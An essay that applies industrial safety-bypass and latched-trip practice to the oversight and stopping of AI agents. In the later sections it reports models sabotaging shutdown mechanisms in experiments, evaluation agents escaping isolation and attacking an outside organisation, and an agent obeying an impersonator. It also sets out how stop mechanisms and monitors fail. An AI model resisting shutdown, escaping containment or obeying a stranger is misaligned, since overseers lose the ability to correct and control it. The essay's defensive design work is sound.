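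Woods (2025) expects that as people delegate more authority to AI agents, the agents will misbehave in the same way, with larger consequences as they become more capable.

### Supervisors of AI agents

Experiments on people who supervise AI agents have begun to appear. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each. An AI agent wrote the code, and the participant decided whether it was ready to hand over. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke one of the requirements. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions.

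Participants readily recognised the visible failures. Of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, they found and fixed 28, or 39 per cent. After 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

The check was correct, but like the valve lamp at Three Mile Island, it confirmed less than people thought. A failed check was also an interlock as well as a display, because participants needed a pass before they could hand over the code. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would have responded to the failure message if they had been free to ignore it.

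A visible failure did little to make participants more vigilant afterwards. In each round of three tasks, they found 39 per cent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure and 40 per cent of those that came after it. Among the defects that came after it, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 out of 24 in the very next task, but only 1 out of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests that alertness fades quickly. But the evidence for any boost is weak, because those 11 tasks came from only six people and the 50 per cent caught in the very next task is not far above the 39 per cent found before the failure.

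Results improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed. More skilled programmers found more of the silent defects (57 per cent for the advanced group, 17 per cent for beginners), but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An inattentive supervisor would also be hard to detect from outside, because eye movements did not reliably distinguish successes from misses, and people who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing than those who missed it.

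More information on the screen may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, the screen listed every step the agent took. People found the list long and repetitive and missed small errors that mattered. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and the person and the agent together got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, a participant believed a log entry showing that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, although the cart in the browser held only two.

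For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it than with the old display. Their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from no change with 12 people. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than with the old display. A display that is easier to read may make people feel that they have checked more than they have.

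*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) also concludes that showing an agent's actions does not by itself ensure effective oversight. It proposes that displays group actions by goal rather than chronologically, and relate them to the user's request. People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who only thought it plausible, so designers who ask users which failures they would notice may get different answers depending on whether those users have experienced them.

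The coding and web-browsing experiments used short tasks with little at stake. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes a similar limitation across the field, where most work is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Professionals may check more carefully when their own company will run the code, or less carefully when they have many other changes to approve that day. The experiments also concerned errors in an agent's work and did not test whether supervisors notice that an agent has stopped or that somebody has switched off one of its safeguards.

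### A light that stays on

A persistent display gives people more than one chance to notice. Suppose an operator glances at a panel every five minutes and notices a particular light on one glance in five. If the light is on for only one glance, the chance of noticing it is 0.2. If it stays on for an hour, there are twelve glances, and the chance is

1 − 0.8¹² ≈ 0.93.

That calculation is too optimistic because it counts each glance as an independent chance. An operator who has decided that a light is unimportant will probably ignore it on the next glance too, and one who doesn't understand the label won't understand it any better an hour later. A light that has been on for weeks comes to look normal. The independent chances come mostly from different people, such as a colleague returning from the plant or the next shift. For them, a light that stays on is often the only evidence on the panel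 of something that happened before they arrived.

If its light reflects the true state, a persistent display can keep the information available, but operators may still not look at it, understand it or have the means to act. A missed light matters less after a latched trip, because the plant stays stopped and only loses production, even if nobody notices for an hour. Under a bypass the plant keeps running, so a missed light can leave it unprotected when the protection is next needed.

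## Bypasses and how they are kept in view

Almost all plants need bypasses, because protective equipment has to be tested and repaired while the process keeps running. IEC 61511 allows them under certain conditions. According to the engineering website Instrumentation Tools, a bypass under the standard either keeps a sensor's signal out of the trip logic, while the operator still sees the reading and its alarms, or holds the final element in its normal position so that it can't trip. The standard treats "override", "defeat", "disable", "force", "inhibit" and "muting" as synonyms for bypassing, but engineers often use some of them more narrowly.

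Suppose the fired heater's fuel valves close when the gas pressure passes 3 bar. *Inhibiting* the pressure signal cuts it off from the logic, which leaves that input with no defined value. Instrumentation Tools therefore prefers an *override* in the narrow sense, which cuts off the signal and substitutes a fixed value, such as 2 bar. *Forcing* has the same effect, but an engineer changes the value directly in the controller with a programming tool. In *muting*, a term from machinery, the safety controls suspend a protection and restore it automatically. On the palletising robot's cell, sensors could mute the light curtain while a full pallet passes through and restore it afterwards.

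### Testing, repair and start-up

To proof-test the heater's pressure trip, a technician connects a hand pump to the sensor and raises the pressure until the logic responds. Without a bypass, a working trip would shut down the heater. Removing the sensor for repair can cause the same problem, because many trip circuits also trip when they lose the signal. Some trips, such as a pump's low-flow trip, have to be suspended at start-up until the equipment is running.

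A short bypass for testing can be well worth its risk. Suppose the trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, and every test finds it. With a test each year, a fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action for 0.5 / 50 = 1 per cent of the time. With a test every five years, the figure is 2.5 / 50 = 5 per cent. Bypassing the trip for eight hours during each yearly test adds only 8 / 8,760, or about 0.1 percentage points. But if the technician forgets to remove the bypass and nobody notices for 30 days, that year's figure rises by 30 / 365, or about 8 percentage points, which leaves the plant less safe than with a test every five years.

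### Why a bypass should not last

A trip should last until a person ends it, because the plant is safe while it is stopped. A bypass leaves the plant without the bypassed protection for as long as it lasts, so it should either expire automatically or keep alerting people until someone ends it.

The latch equation shows how the two interact. Let *B* be 1 while a bypass is active. Then

*L*(next) = (*D* and not *B*) or (*L* and not *R*).

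While *B* is 1, a demand can't set the latch. A trip that has already happened stays latched, because *B* does not appear in the second term. But if someone applies a bypass after the trip and then presses reset, the latch releases even though the pressure is still too high. An operator frustrated by a heater that won't reset could discover this by accident, so the logic should block resets while a bypass is active, unless the start-up procedure requires that bypass.

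### When a bypass ends too early

The equation also shows a drawback of automatic expiry. If *B* returns to 0 while the sensor is still on the workbench, the lost signal counts as a demand and the heater trips. The trip is safe in itself, but it interrupts production, and the start-up that follows may need bypasses of its own. After a trip like this, staff may request a 24-hour bypass for their next two-hour job, or avoid the official bypass.

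According to Kenexis, operators usually request bypasses on the screens of the ordinary control system, which passes the requests to the safety system over a data link. If the link fails, they can't cancel a bypass from the screen. Kenexis recommends adding a key switch wired directly to the safety controller. When the link fails, an alarm sounds and the bypasses stay in place, and the operator can remove them by turning the key back to "normal". Kenexis prefers this to having the safety system remove all bypasses as soon as it loses the link, which would shut down the process if one of the bypassed sensors was out of service.

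A time limit can work similarly. The alarm might sound half an hour before the limit, so that somebody can restore the sensor or get permission for an extension. If nobody responds, the right outcome depends on the equipment. If the plant trips only when two of three sensors agree, the bypass can expire, because the bypassed sensor can't trip the plant by itself. For a single sensor, a repeated alarm that also reaches a supervisor may be better than a trip, as long as something else is protecting the plant. If that protection is a person watching a gauge, the bypass should end no later than that person's shift.

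### Permission, keys and limits

IEC 61511 lets a process continue with a protective device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that adequate *compensating measures* are in place. These are planned and documented substitutes for the weakened protection. For the heater, the plant might post an operator at a manual gas valve, with a second gauge and an instruction to close the valve at 2.8 bar. An operator is usually less reliable than the trip, so this substitute is acceptable only for a short time.

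The operator must know what to do before and during a bypass and before removing it, and how long it may last. Every bypass needs authorisation, an indication and a log entry. Bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown working, so that an operator at a gas valve, for example, can still hear the high-pressure alarm and press the stop button.

Most safety systems share the operator's screens with the ordinary control system, and a fault there could send a bypass command that nobody gave. According to the clauses Kenexis quotes from the 2016 edition, designers must allow for credible failures of the shared screens, and wrong information from the control system must not compromise safety. Keys or passwords, backed by management controls, must protect the means of bypassing against unauthorised use.

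Kenexis describes four bypass designs. A separate key switch for every sensor easily meets the requirements, but it takes a lot of space and money and makes each bypass tedious. A common alternative combines an on-screen switch with one physical "bypass enable" key, and the safety controller accepts a bypass only if both are set. However, staff may leave the key in the enable position for far too long. In the third design, the safety controller responds to each request with a confirmation prompt and applies the bypass only after receiving confirmation. The fourth gives the safety system its own screen. This looks the most robust, but that screen can fail too, so the design still needs the enable key or the confirmation step.

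Limits on simultaneous bypasses prevent people from removing a whole protection one reasonable step at a time. If two of three sensors must agree to trip the plant, and each bypass substitutes a normal reading, one bypass leaves two sensors that can still trip the plant together. A second bypass leaves only one, which cannot trip the plant alone. Each technician may have had a good reason and a valid permit. The logic can refuse the second request, or a selector switch that allows only one position at a time can make a second bypass physically impossible.

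While a bypass is active, a reminder alarm can repeat at intervals, and the log can provide a list of active bypasses for shift handover. The incoming operator should go through the list with the outgoing one, checking why each protection is off, what is replacing it and when it should be restored.

### A switch and a piece of wire

All these controls depend on the safety system detecting the bypass. Instrumentation Tools compares several methods, which differ mainly in this respect.

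| Method | What the safety controller can detect | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Jumper wire at the sensor or in a cabinet | Nothing | A normal signal |
| Selector switch in front of the controller's inputs | Nothing, unless the switch also has its own input | The switch, if someone goes to look |
| Forced value | The forced value and the real one, on the engineers' workstation | No direct indication |
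| Maintenance override switch | The request and the bypass | The real reading, an indication and an alarm |

A *jumper* is a short wire that joins two terminals. In a circuit that trips when a wire is cut, a closed contact means "normal", and a jumper across the sensor's terminals produces the same signal. The circuit therefore detects a broken cable but not a jumper, and a protected heater and an unprotected one look the same on any screen fed by that controller. The tape on the bakery mixer's hinge switch has the same effect.

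Staff then have to rely on permits, tags and somebody opening the cabinet to look. Instrumentation Tools warns that this person may still miss twisted wires in a crowded cabinet. A proof test would reveal the jumper, because nothing would happen when the technician raised the pressure past the limit, but the next test may be a year away.

A *maintenance override switch* works inside the safety controller's program. The sensor stays connected, so the operator can see the real pressure throughout, and the controller can automatically raise the alarm and log the override. Forcing falls between these methods. IEC 61511 forbids forcing while the safety system is in service unless procedures and access security are in place, and requires an announcement or an alarm, as appropriate.

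### Nuclear power stations

American nuclear rules call for bypasses to be indicated automatically, so that the indication doesn't depend on anyone remembering to switch on a lamp. NRC's *Bypassed and Inoperable Status Indication for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (1984), a letter to a utility, cites section 4.13 of IEEE 279, the forerunner of IEEE 603. That section requires the control room to show when staff have bypassed redundant parts of a safety system or deliberately made them inoperable. The letter refers the utility to Regulatory Guide 1.47 for design guidance. The NRC also included automatic indication in its action plan after Three Mile Island, where closed valves had blocked the emergency feedwater.

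According to *The Design Of A Bypassed And Inoperable Status Monitoring System* (Bagchi, Gupta and Mandava, 1985), the guide extends the indication beyond bypass switches to the systems that support the protection and the equipment that the protection operates. If staff shut off an emergency pump's cooling water to mend a leak, the pump may overheat soon after it starts, even though nobody has touched the pump or its trip logic. The control room should therefore show the pump as inoperable. This matters most where there are two pumps, because a technician about to isolate the second needs to know that the first is already out of service.

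The NRC revised the guide in 2010 (*Notice of Issuance of Regulatory Guide*, 2010), and the new version endorses the 1991 edition of IEEE 603. The later *Regulatory Guide Periodic Review* found no issues with it. An automatic system can still report only what its designers connected to it, such as valve positions and circuit breakers, so it would not detect a jumper.

### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas from a well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed eleven people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes several bypassed protections. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that the crew routinely set some gas detectors to "inhibited". In that state, a detection appeared on the control panel but no alarm sounded. The purpose was to stop false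 alarms from waking people at night. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*, the technician had reported the practice to his supervisors, who said their orders were to keep it that way.

It is hard to tell how much the inhibited detectors contributed to the disaster. The officer on watch knew about several gas alarms on the bridge before the first explosion. According to the Coast Guard, the crew had to sound the general alarm by hand in any case, and they did not do so after two detectors activated, although procedure required it. The gas detectors did not shut down the engines automatically either. The officer had the controls to do so, but no training or procedure on when to use them. *Critical Alarms*, an article on the maritime news site gCaptain, adds that too few people were on watch to start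 every safety system by hand as fast as events required. An inhibited detector can be acceptable if a person at the panel will respond to it, but that person needs instructions and enough time.

The crew had also bypassed a protection on the control panel for the blowout preventer, the equipment that should seal the well. Air pressure inside the panel kept gas away from its electrical parts, and a loss of pressure was meant to cut the power. Opening the panel doors also triggered this cut-off, so the crew left it in bypass. A crew member had told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years", but this is hearsay. The investigators could not establish exactly where the gas ignited, so this bypass may have made no difference.

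The clearest evidence about displays comes from an audit seven months before the explosion. The fire and gas panel in the drillers' cabin was correctly showing several active conditions, including "fire and gas override", but the driller and assistant driller on duty did not know about them.

### The Bayer explosion

On 28 August 2008, a vessel exploded during a restart at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killing two workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011) explains how staff came to bypass the plant's interlocks, which were on display and password-protected.

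The vessel, called the residue treater, broke down leftover methomyl, an insecticide, in hot solvent. The reaction releases heat, so the methomyl had to enter slowly and decompose as it entered. Operators were supposed to fill the vessel partly with solvent, start it circulating and heat it to 135 °C. One interlock kept the feed valve shut until the contents were hot enough, and another until they were circulating. If methomyl entered a cold vessel, it would accumulate and later decompose all at once.

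But the heater usually reached only about 130 °C. When the solvent was 5 to 10 degrees short, some operators had become used to bypassing the temperature interlock and opening the valve by hand. The heat of the reaction then raised the temperature the rest of the way. Operators shouldn't have had access to the bypass, but supervisors commonly left themselves logged in so that operators could get past troublesome protections during start-ups. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In House Testimony CSB Chairman John Bresland Cites Significant Lapses* reports his later testimony that managers and engineers had long known about the practice.

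On 28 August, nobody had filled the vessel with solvent or heated it. Operators again bypassed the temperature interlock, and programmers working on a new control system had left the circulation interlock in bypass. At about 4 a.m., an operator opened the feed valve. By early evening the vessel was about 30 per cent full, at 60 to 65 °C. Faults earlier in the process had raised the feed's methomyl content to as much as 40 per cent, nearly twice the usual amount. Soon after the circulation pump started, the temperature began to climb, and at 10:33 p.m. the vessel burst.

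A bypass made for solvent that was 5 degrees too cold also allowed solvent that was 70 degrees too cold. If engineers had reviewed the practice and found 125 °C safe, they could have lowered the interlock's limit to that figure. The interlock would then have let the operators work with the weak heater and still blocked the feed on 28 August. A better heater would also have removed the reason for the bypass.

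More than 18 hours and two shift changes passed between the opening of the valve and the explosion. The night shift did not tell the day shift that it had started feeding the vessel, so the day operator believed it was empty and did not take the required sample. Later, the outgoing operator did not pass on a laboratory result that showed far too much methomyl. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that proper handovers would most likely have prevented the explosion. A handover that went through the active bypasses would have led operators to ask why the residue treater's interlocks were off.

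The engineers who analysed the plant's hazards in 2005 also assumed the interlocks would be working, so they asked for no further protection. During the fire, emergency staff similarly took a gas analyser's silence as a sign that no toxic gas was escaping, not knowing that the analyser had been faulty since May.

### AI safeguards switched off for tests

AI developers often surround a model with *classifiers*, programs that screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Evaluators have to switch these off to find out what the model itself could do for an attacker, since otherwise they would largely be measuring the classifiers. Evaluators disclosed such tests in 2026. Unlike a proof test, which checks the protection, these tests measure how dangerous the model is without it. This is reasonable before a model's release, but the evaluators then depend on a compensating measure, usually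 isolation, in which the model runs in a closed computing environment that should give it no route to real systems.

Other disclosures in 2026 showed that staff had sometimes wrongly assumed this isolation was in place. In some misconfigured evaluations, models broke into real organisations' systems. When the classifiers are also off, such a mistake leaves neither protection working.

Safeguards can be off without the people in charge knowing. Evaluators who switch off classifiers know they have done so, but the security staff on duty may not, just as Bayer's day shift did not know what the night shift had started. When isolation is missing because of a wrong setting, nobody may have decided to remove it, so, as with a forgotten jumper, a log of bypasses would have no entry. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents only days later. This suggests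 that the people running the test had no display showing that the agents had got out, or that nobody understood what it showed.

A setting marked "internet access: off" is only a command, like the signal to the relief valve at Three Mile Island. A test program inside the environment could try to reach an outside address every minute, and the evaluation could stop if an attempt succeeds. This checks only the routes the program tries, so staff would also need to watch traffic at the boundary. To limit simultaneous bypasses, the software that starts evaluations could block any run with classifiers off unless the isolation check has just passed.

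A time limit is easier to apply here than in a plant, because stopping an evaluation rarely endangers anyone. When the time runs out, the evaluation should stop and its results should be marked as incomplete. If the classifiers came back on and the evaluation continued, they would block some of the later answers and make the model look less capable than it is.

Passwords need particular care with AI agents. At Bayer, an operator could use a supervisor's open login. Similarly, an agent running under an engineer's account could have permission to switch off its own safeguards. That permission should belong to an account the agent cannot use.

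## Where a stop can be held in an AI agent

An AI model can only make requests, which its host program carries out or refuses. A programmer can therefore latch a stop in the host program even if nobody can predict what the model will request next. The latch is a stored value that means "stopped" and a check of that value before every action. The model can keep making requests, but the host program refuses them.

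Suppose a mail-order company uses an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders, pays refunds through the company's bank and replies. An operator sees that it is refunding people whose parcels arrived safely, and sets a latch that prevents the host program running the agent from issuing any more refunds. Some payments may already be waiting at the bank, and a second copy of the program may be running on another server, so the operator has to stop the agent in several places.

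### Telling the model to stop

The operator's quickest option is to type "stop all refunds" into the agent's chat window. The model will probably comply, but the instruction is only more text for it to take into account. Typing it doesn't change the host program, which will still pay a refund if the model requests one an hour later. The instruction may also get lost when the host program shortens a long conversation to fit the limit on how much text the model can take in at once.

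*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes experiments in which a server sent agents a message that denied them access, asked them to slow down or gave a warning. Compliance among five agents from three vendors depended strongly on the model. The request to slow down had no demonstrable effect, and no agent passed on the warning. To stop a running agent, the paper recommends enforcement, such as killing its process and revoking its credentials.

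Perez cites a study by Schlatter and colleagues that ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish their task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Most models became more likely to resist when that instruction was moved into the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that rank above a user's messages. The tasks were artificial, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The sabotage worked only because the host program carried out the model's requests, and a programmer can put the shutdown mechanism beyond the reach of the agent's tools.

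A model may also obey the wrong person. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. If a stop command goes through the host program, that program can require a login.

### Seven places to stop an agent

Perez lists six places where someone can stop an agent, from the model down to the power supply. The table below leaves out the processors and the power supply, which most companies using agents don't control. It adds credentials, scheduled jobs and sub-agents, which can keep an agent's work going after its main program has stopped.

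| Site | What "stopped" means | Who can confirm it | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model serving** (the computers that run the model) | The model no longer answers this agent | The company that runs the model | The host program, and requests it has already received |
| **Host program** | It carries out no requests, and nothing starts it again | Whoever runs the server | Separate commands it has started, and copies on other servers |
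| **Credentials** | Every service rejects the agent's keys and passwords | The issuer of each credential, by testing it | Open sessions at services that check a key only at login |
| **Network access** | No traffic from the agent gets out | Whoever runs the firewall | Work on the agent's own machine, and messages already sent |
| **Scheduled jobs** | No timer will start work for the agent | Whoever runs each scheduler | Jobs that have already started |
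| **Delegated sub-agents** | Each sub-agent has stopped at all its own sites | Whoever runs each sub-agent | Any sub-agent that nobody recorded |
| **Outside services** | They have finished or cancelled everything the agent ordered | Each service | Completed payments, delivered emails and changed records |

Killing the host program does not act as a latch, because many servers automatically restart a program that has exited. A scheduled job can also restart it. If the refund agent has scheduled a review of unanswered complaints for 2 a.m. each day, and the operator kills the program at noon, the server will start a new copy fourteen hours later. The new copy therefore has to check the latch before doing anything else.

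A network block may also only postpone the work, since the host program may queue unsent emails and send them all when the connection returns. Perez points out that if the operator cuts off just one service, the program may retry, use a substitute or find another route. Cutting the power stops everything on the machine at once, but it can destroy the logs of what the agent did.

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revoking an agent's credentials can also invalidate every credential derived from them, including those of sub-agents, so the operator doesn't have to find each sub-agent first. The paper also describes NVIDIA's OpenShell, software that runs agents in closed environments called sandboxes. When a sandbox restarts, OpenShell issues fresh credentials and the old ones stop working. This makes stolen credentials useless, but it also gives the restarted agent access again. The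 program that issues the credentials should therefore check the latch first. Deleting the sandbox is more lasting, since the frozen agent then can't resume.

A key that expires by itself helps when the operator can't reach the bank to revoke it. Suppose each key works for 15 minutes and the company's server normally renews it. The operator then only has to stop the renewals, as a supervisor can stop a machine by withholding heartbeats. But at one refund every 20 seconds, the agent could still pay 45 more customers before its key expired.

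Sub-agents are easy to overlook. The refund agent might delegate parcel tracking to a sub-agent that runs on a courier's server and has its own login. To be able to find it later, the company needs the host program to add every sub-agent to a list before starting it. Several agents may also share a file store and leave messages for one another there, so Perez counts the channel between agents as another place where a stop can be held.

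Outside services hold work that the company can no longer stop by itself. If the bank has thirty refunds waiting for its five o'clock run, only the bank can cancel them. An outside organisation may also act first. In July 2026, Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents before OpenAI knew the agents were its own.

### The chance that everything has stopped

Holding the stop at a single site may be enough. If the bank has revoked the agent's key, a scheduled job that is still active can't pay anyone. But the job can still send emails, and the operator may not know which sites the remaining work depends on. A display should therefore show the whole agent as stopped only when every site has confirmed the stop.

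Take a simpler agent that has no sub-agents and schedules no jobs, which leaves five sites. If each stop command works with a probability of 0.99 and the failures are independent, the chance that all five work is

0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95.

About one stop in twenty leaves something running. With all seven sites, the chance of a complete stop falls to 0.93. Each added site makes an incomplete stop more likely because every site has to work, whereas an added protection layer in a chemical plant reduces the risk.

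Whether the failures are independent matters less here than it did for the plant, because the chance that at least one of five sites fails can't exceed 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 in either case. But a shared fault can make the stop fail at several sites at once. If all five commands go through one control panel and the panel breaks, the agent keeps running at every site.

If the display shows which sites have confirmed the stop, an operator can resend the command to the others. Suppose a failed command works on a second attempt 90 per cent of the time. Each site then stops with probability 0.999, and all five stop with probability of about 0.995.

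### A latch with four states

The refund agent's host program could have four states: running, paused, stopped and cleared for restart.

| State | What the host program does | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| **Running** | Carries out the model's requests | "RUNNING", the current task and the last completed action |
| **Paused** | Carries out nothing, but keeps the task ready to continue | "PAUSED", who or what paused it, and the request that is waiting |
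| **Stopped** | Refuses every request and sends stop commands to the other sites | "STOPPING, 5 of 7 sites confirmed", then "STOPPED" and the cause |
| **Cleared for restart** | Still refuses every request | "CLEARED, NOT RUNNING", who cleared it and when the clearance expires |

People and programs can change the state only in these ways:

| Change | Who or what may cause it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
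| Running to paused | Any operator, a monitor or the agent | None |
| Paused to running | An operator | No monitor is signalling a demand |
| Running or paused to stopped | Any operator, a monitor, the agent or a missed heartbeat | None |
| Stopped to cleared | A person with authority to reset | The demand has gone and every site has confirmed the stop |
| Cleared to running | An operator, with a start command | The clearance is still valid |
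| Cleared to stopped | Any of the causes of a stop, or the expiry of the clearance | None |

The table has no direct transition from stopped to running. The agent can pause or stop itself, which is useful if the model's output indicates a possible problem, but it can't undo either. As with the heater's latch, a demand takes priority over a reset. A monitor can fail to detect a problem, so the absence of a demand doesn't prove the agent is safe to restart.

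In a hypothetical case, the operator presses stop at 11:40. The host program refuses the next refund at once, and by 11:41 six of the seven sites have confirmed. At 12:15 the bank replies that it has cancelled nine payments but three had already gone through, and the display changes from "STOPPING" to "STOPPED". That afternoon, staff discover that the courier has changed the wording of its delivery messages, which led the agent to treat parcels left with a neighbour as lost. They correct the agent's instructions and test it on that morning's emails. A manager then presses reset, and an operator starts the agent. The host program has discarded every request from before the stop, so the first refund after the restart has to come from a new request.

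### After a crash or reboot

The simplest rule is that the host program always starts as stopped, whatever state it was in before. If the agent was running, nobody yet knows which of its last actions finished. If it was paused, the crash has probably erased the task it was meant to continue. An earlier clearance no longer applies, because the system has changed since the person who gave the clearance checked it. The operator might see "STOPPED: server restarted at 03:12, two actions without a recorded result".

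If the program always starts as stopped, a copy that somebody starts on another server will be stopped too. But this rule can lead to many resets. If a company's servers restart every night for updates, someone has to reset the agent every morning and will soon do so without looking. The designer could instead keep the state on disk and, after a restart, let an agent that had been running continue if every action in its log has a recorded result. The host program must then write a stop to disk before confirming it. Otherwise a crash a moment later could bring the agent back as running after the operator had seen "STOPPED". If the record is missing or unreadable, the program should start as stopped.

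The agent must not be able to change the record. Many agents can edit files and run commands on the same server as their host program, so they could alter the record or the code that checks it. The latch should therefore run under a separate account or, better, on a separate machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes NVIDIA's Sentry, a design that watches agents from hardware separate from the machine they run on. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary.

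An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to a similar principle, called interruptibility. Under it, human operators should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls for doing this. Developers should build these controls outside the agent's reasoning and allow graded responses, from slowing the agent down to pausing, isolating or terminating it. Whoever controls the environment the agent runs in is responsible for reversing its effects where necessary. The principle sets no conditions for a restart, so a system could satisfy it without a latch.

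### A gateway with final states

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) describes an open-source gateway, a host program that connects an AI assistant to models, chat services and tools. Each task runs in a session, which starts as pending, becomes running, and can be paused and resumed. A session ends as stopped, completed or failed, and the gateway does not let it leave any of these three states. One command stops all sessions. The gateway sends out each change of state immediately, so that a separate screen for the operator can show it. It can also record the change in a log where each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, which exposes later alterations.

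A stopped session can never run again, so Metere's stop is stricter than the four-state design in that respect. However, it has no equivalent of the "cleared for restart" state. An operator who wants to continue has to start a new session, and the old session's final state doesn't prevent anyone from giving the new one the same faulty task. The refund agent could be running again within a minute. To make a stop last, a company would have to add a latch for the whole task that every new session checks before it starts. It could also test whether the task comes back after someone stops a session, then kills and restarts the gateway.

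The gateway lets designers mark certain kinds of action as needing approval, and the session then waits for a person to allow or deny each one. If somebody stops the session during that wait, the request ends too, so a colleague who clicks "allow" on it an hour later can't trigger a payment.

### Cooperative and forced stops

Metere's gateway uses *cooperative* stopping. The agent's code passes a checkpoint between actions, where it waits if the session is paused and ends if somebody has stopped the session. The model can't skip a checkpoint, because checkpoints are part of the program around it, but a programmer may forget to put one in. A *forced* stop ends the program immediately. Metere chose checkpoints because ending a program partway through a change can leave its data inconsistent.

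With a cooperative stop, the operator may have to wait. If the agent has just begun a 20-minute database update, it will not reach the next checkpoint until the update finishes. Designers can combine cooperative and forced stops, for example by allowing the agent 10 seconds to reach a checkpoint and then ending it by force. The display should show which kind of stop occurred, because the operator has more to check after a forced stop.

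Users usually assume that an agent cannot take actions that need approval while it is paused, cancelled or past its time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested the controls in agent frameworks, the ready-made software programmers use to build host programs, and found that this assumption was false for several independently designed frameworks. The tests used no AI model, so the faults lay in ordinary code. Programmers can find and repair such faults, but a "cancel" button in a well-known framework may not block these actions.

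*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) reports a test in which 16 agents built on Metere's gateway ran simulations on a supercomputing system. During a 10.2-second pause, no agent sent a request to its model, but one request sent before the pause still completed. In an earlier run, a faulty command waiting for input that never came kept two agents running for about 16 and 24 minutes. The gateway now ends leftover commands when a run finishes, and in the final run every agent exited within a second of its last reply.

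Leftover commands can also get around a block on network access. Metere's gateway checks connections made by its own program and plug-ins, but not by separate programs they start, such as a command-line download tool. Metere therefore tells companies with strict requirements to add a block in the operating system. The gateway passed all 356 of the project's own tests, but these can't replace an independent test of whether everything stops.

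### Half-finished actions

The refund agent first tells the bank to pay, then marks the refund as paid in the company's database. If the agent is forced to stop between these steps, the customer has the money but the database still shows the refund as due. After the restart, the agent may pay it again.

A careful programmer has the agent log each refund, with a unique reference number, before it contacts the bank. After a stop, the log shows every refund that has no recorded result, so staff can ask the bank about them. If the bank rejects a second payment with the same number, the agent can safely repeat any request whose outcome is unknown. Emails rarely have this protection, so a customer may get the same apology twice if the agent repeats the request.

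Stopping an agent doesn't reverse the actions it has already completed. For each reversible action, Metere's gateway can store an *inverse*, an operation that undoes it. To roll back, the gateway runs the inverses, starting with the one for the most recent action. If an agent has created a customer record and then added an order to it, the order has to be removed first. If one inverse fails, the gateway records the failure and continues with the rest.

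By default, the store can take up half of the computer's memory. When it is full, the gateway drops the oldest entries, and those actions become permanent, so a mistake that nobody notices for a week may be too old to reverse. Some actions have no real inverse. The company can ask a customer to return a refund, but the customer may have spent it, and nobody can make people forget an email they have read. The Singapore principle's requirement for reversal "at any point" is therefore only partly achievable, which is a good reason to require approval before actions that can't be undone.

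### An AI optimiser above a plant's trip

Stopping an AI system is much easier if it only advises a plant that has its own protection. A distillation column, for example, separates liquids by boiling them. An AI optimiser reads the column's temperatures and pressures and chooses a target temperature that saves energy. The basic process control system adjusts the heating to reach this target. A separate safety instrumented system trips the column if the pressure gets too high, whatever target the AI has chosen.

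In this arrangement the AI outputs only a target number, and the control system can reject any target outside a fixed range. An operator can also turn a selector from "AI" to "manual" so that the control system ignores the AI. The selector stays where the operator left it, whether or not the AI keeps calculating. In a field test by the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR, a learning program controlled part of a chemical plant for 35 days, while the plant's safety systems still handled trips.

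CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design from Australia's national science agency, lets people turn off the AI component while the rest of the system keeps running, and a fallback can return the system to its state before the AI's last decision. For the column, the control system can restore the old target at once, but the column may need an hour to cool. CSIRO warns that frequent switching may disturb a system that has to respond in real time. Keeping the AI's last target may be no better if that target is why someone switched the AI off, so the designer might choose a moderate fallback target and have the control system approach it slowly.

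The trip makes a bad target less dangerous, but an optimiser that runs the column closer to its limits can cause more trips. Suppose the trip fails on one demand in a hundred. If the optimiser raises the demand rate from one every ten years to one a year, the expected accident rate rises from one every 1,000 years to one every 100 years, even though the protective system hasn't changed. The optimiser must also have no access to the trip's limits or bypasses.

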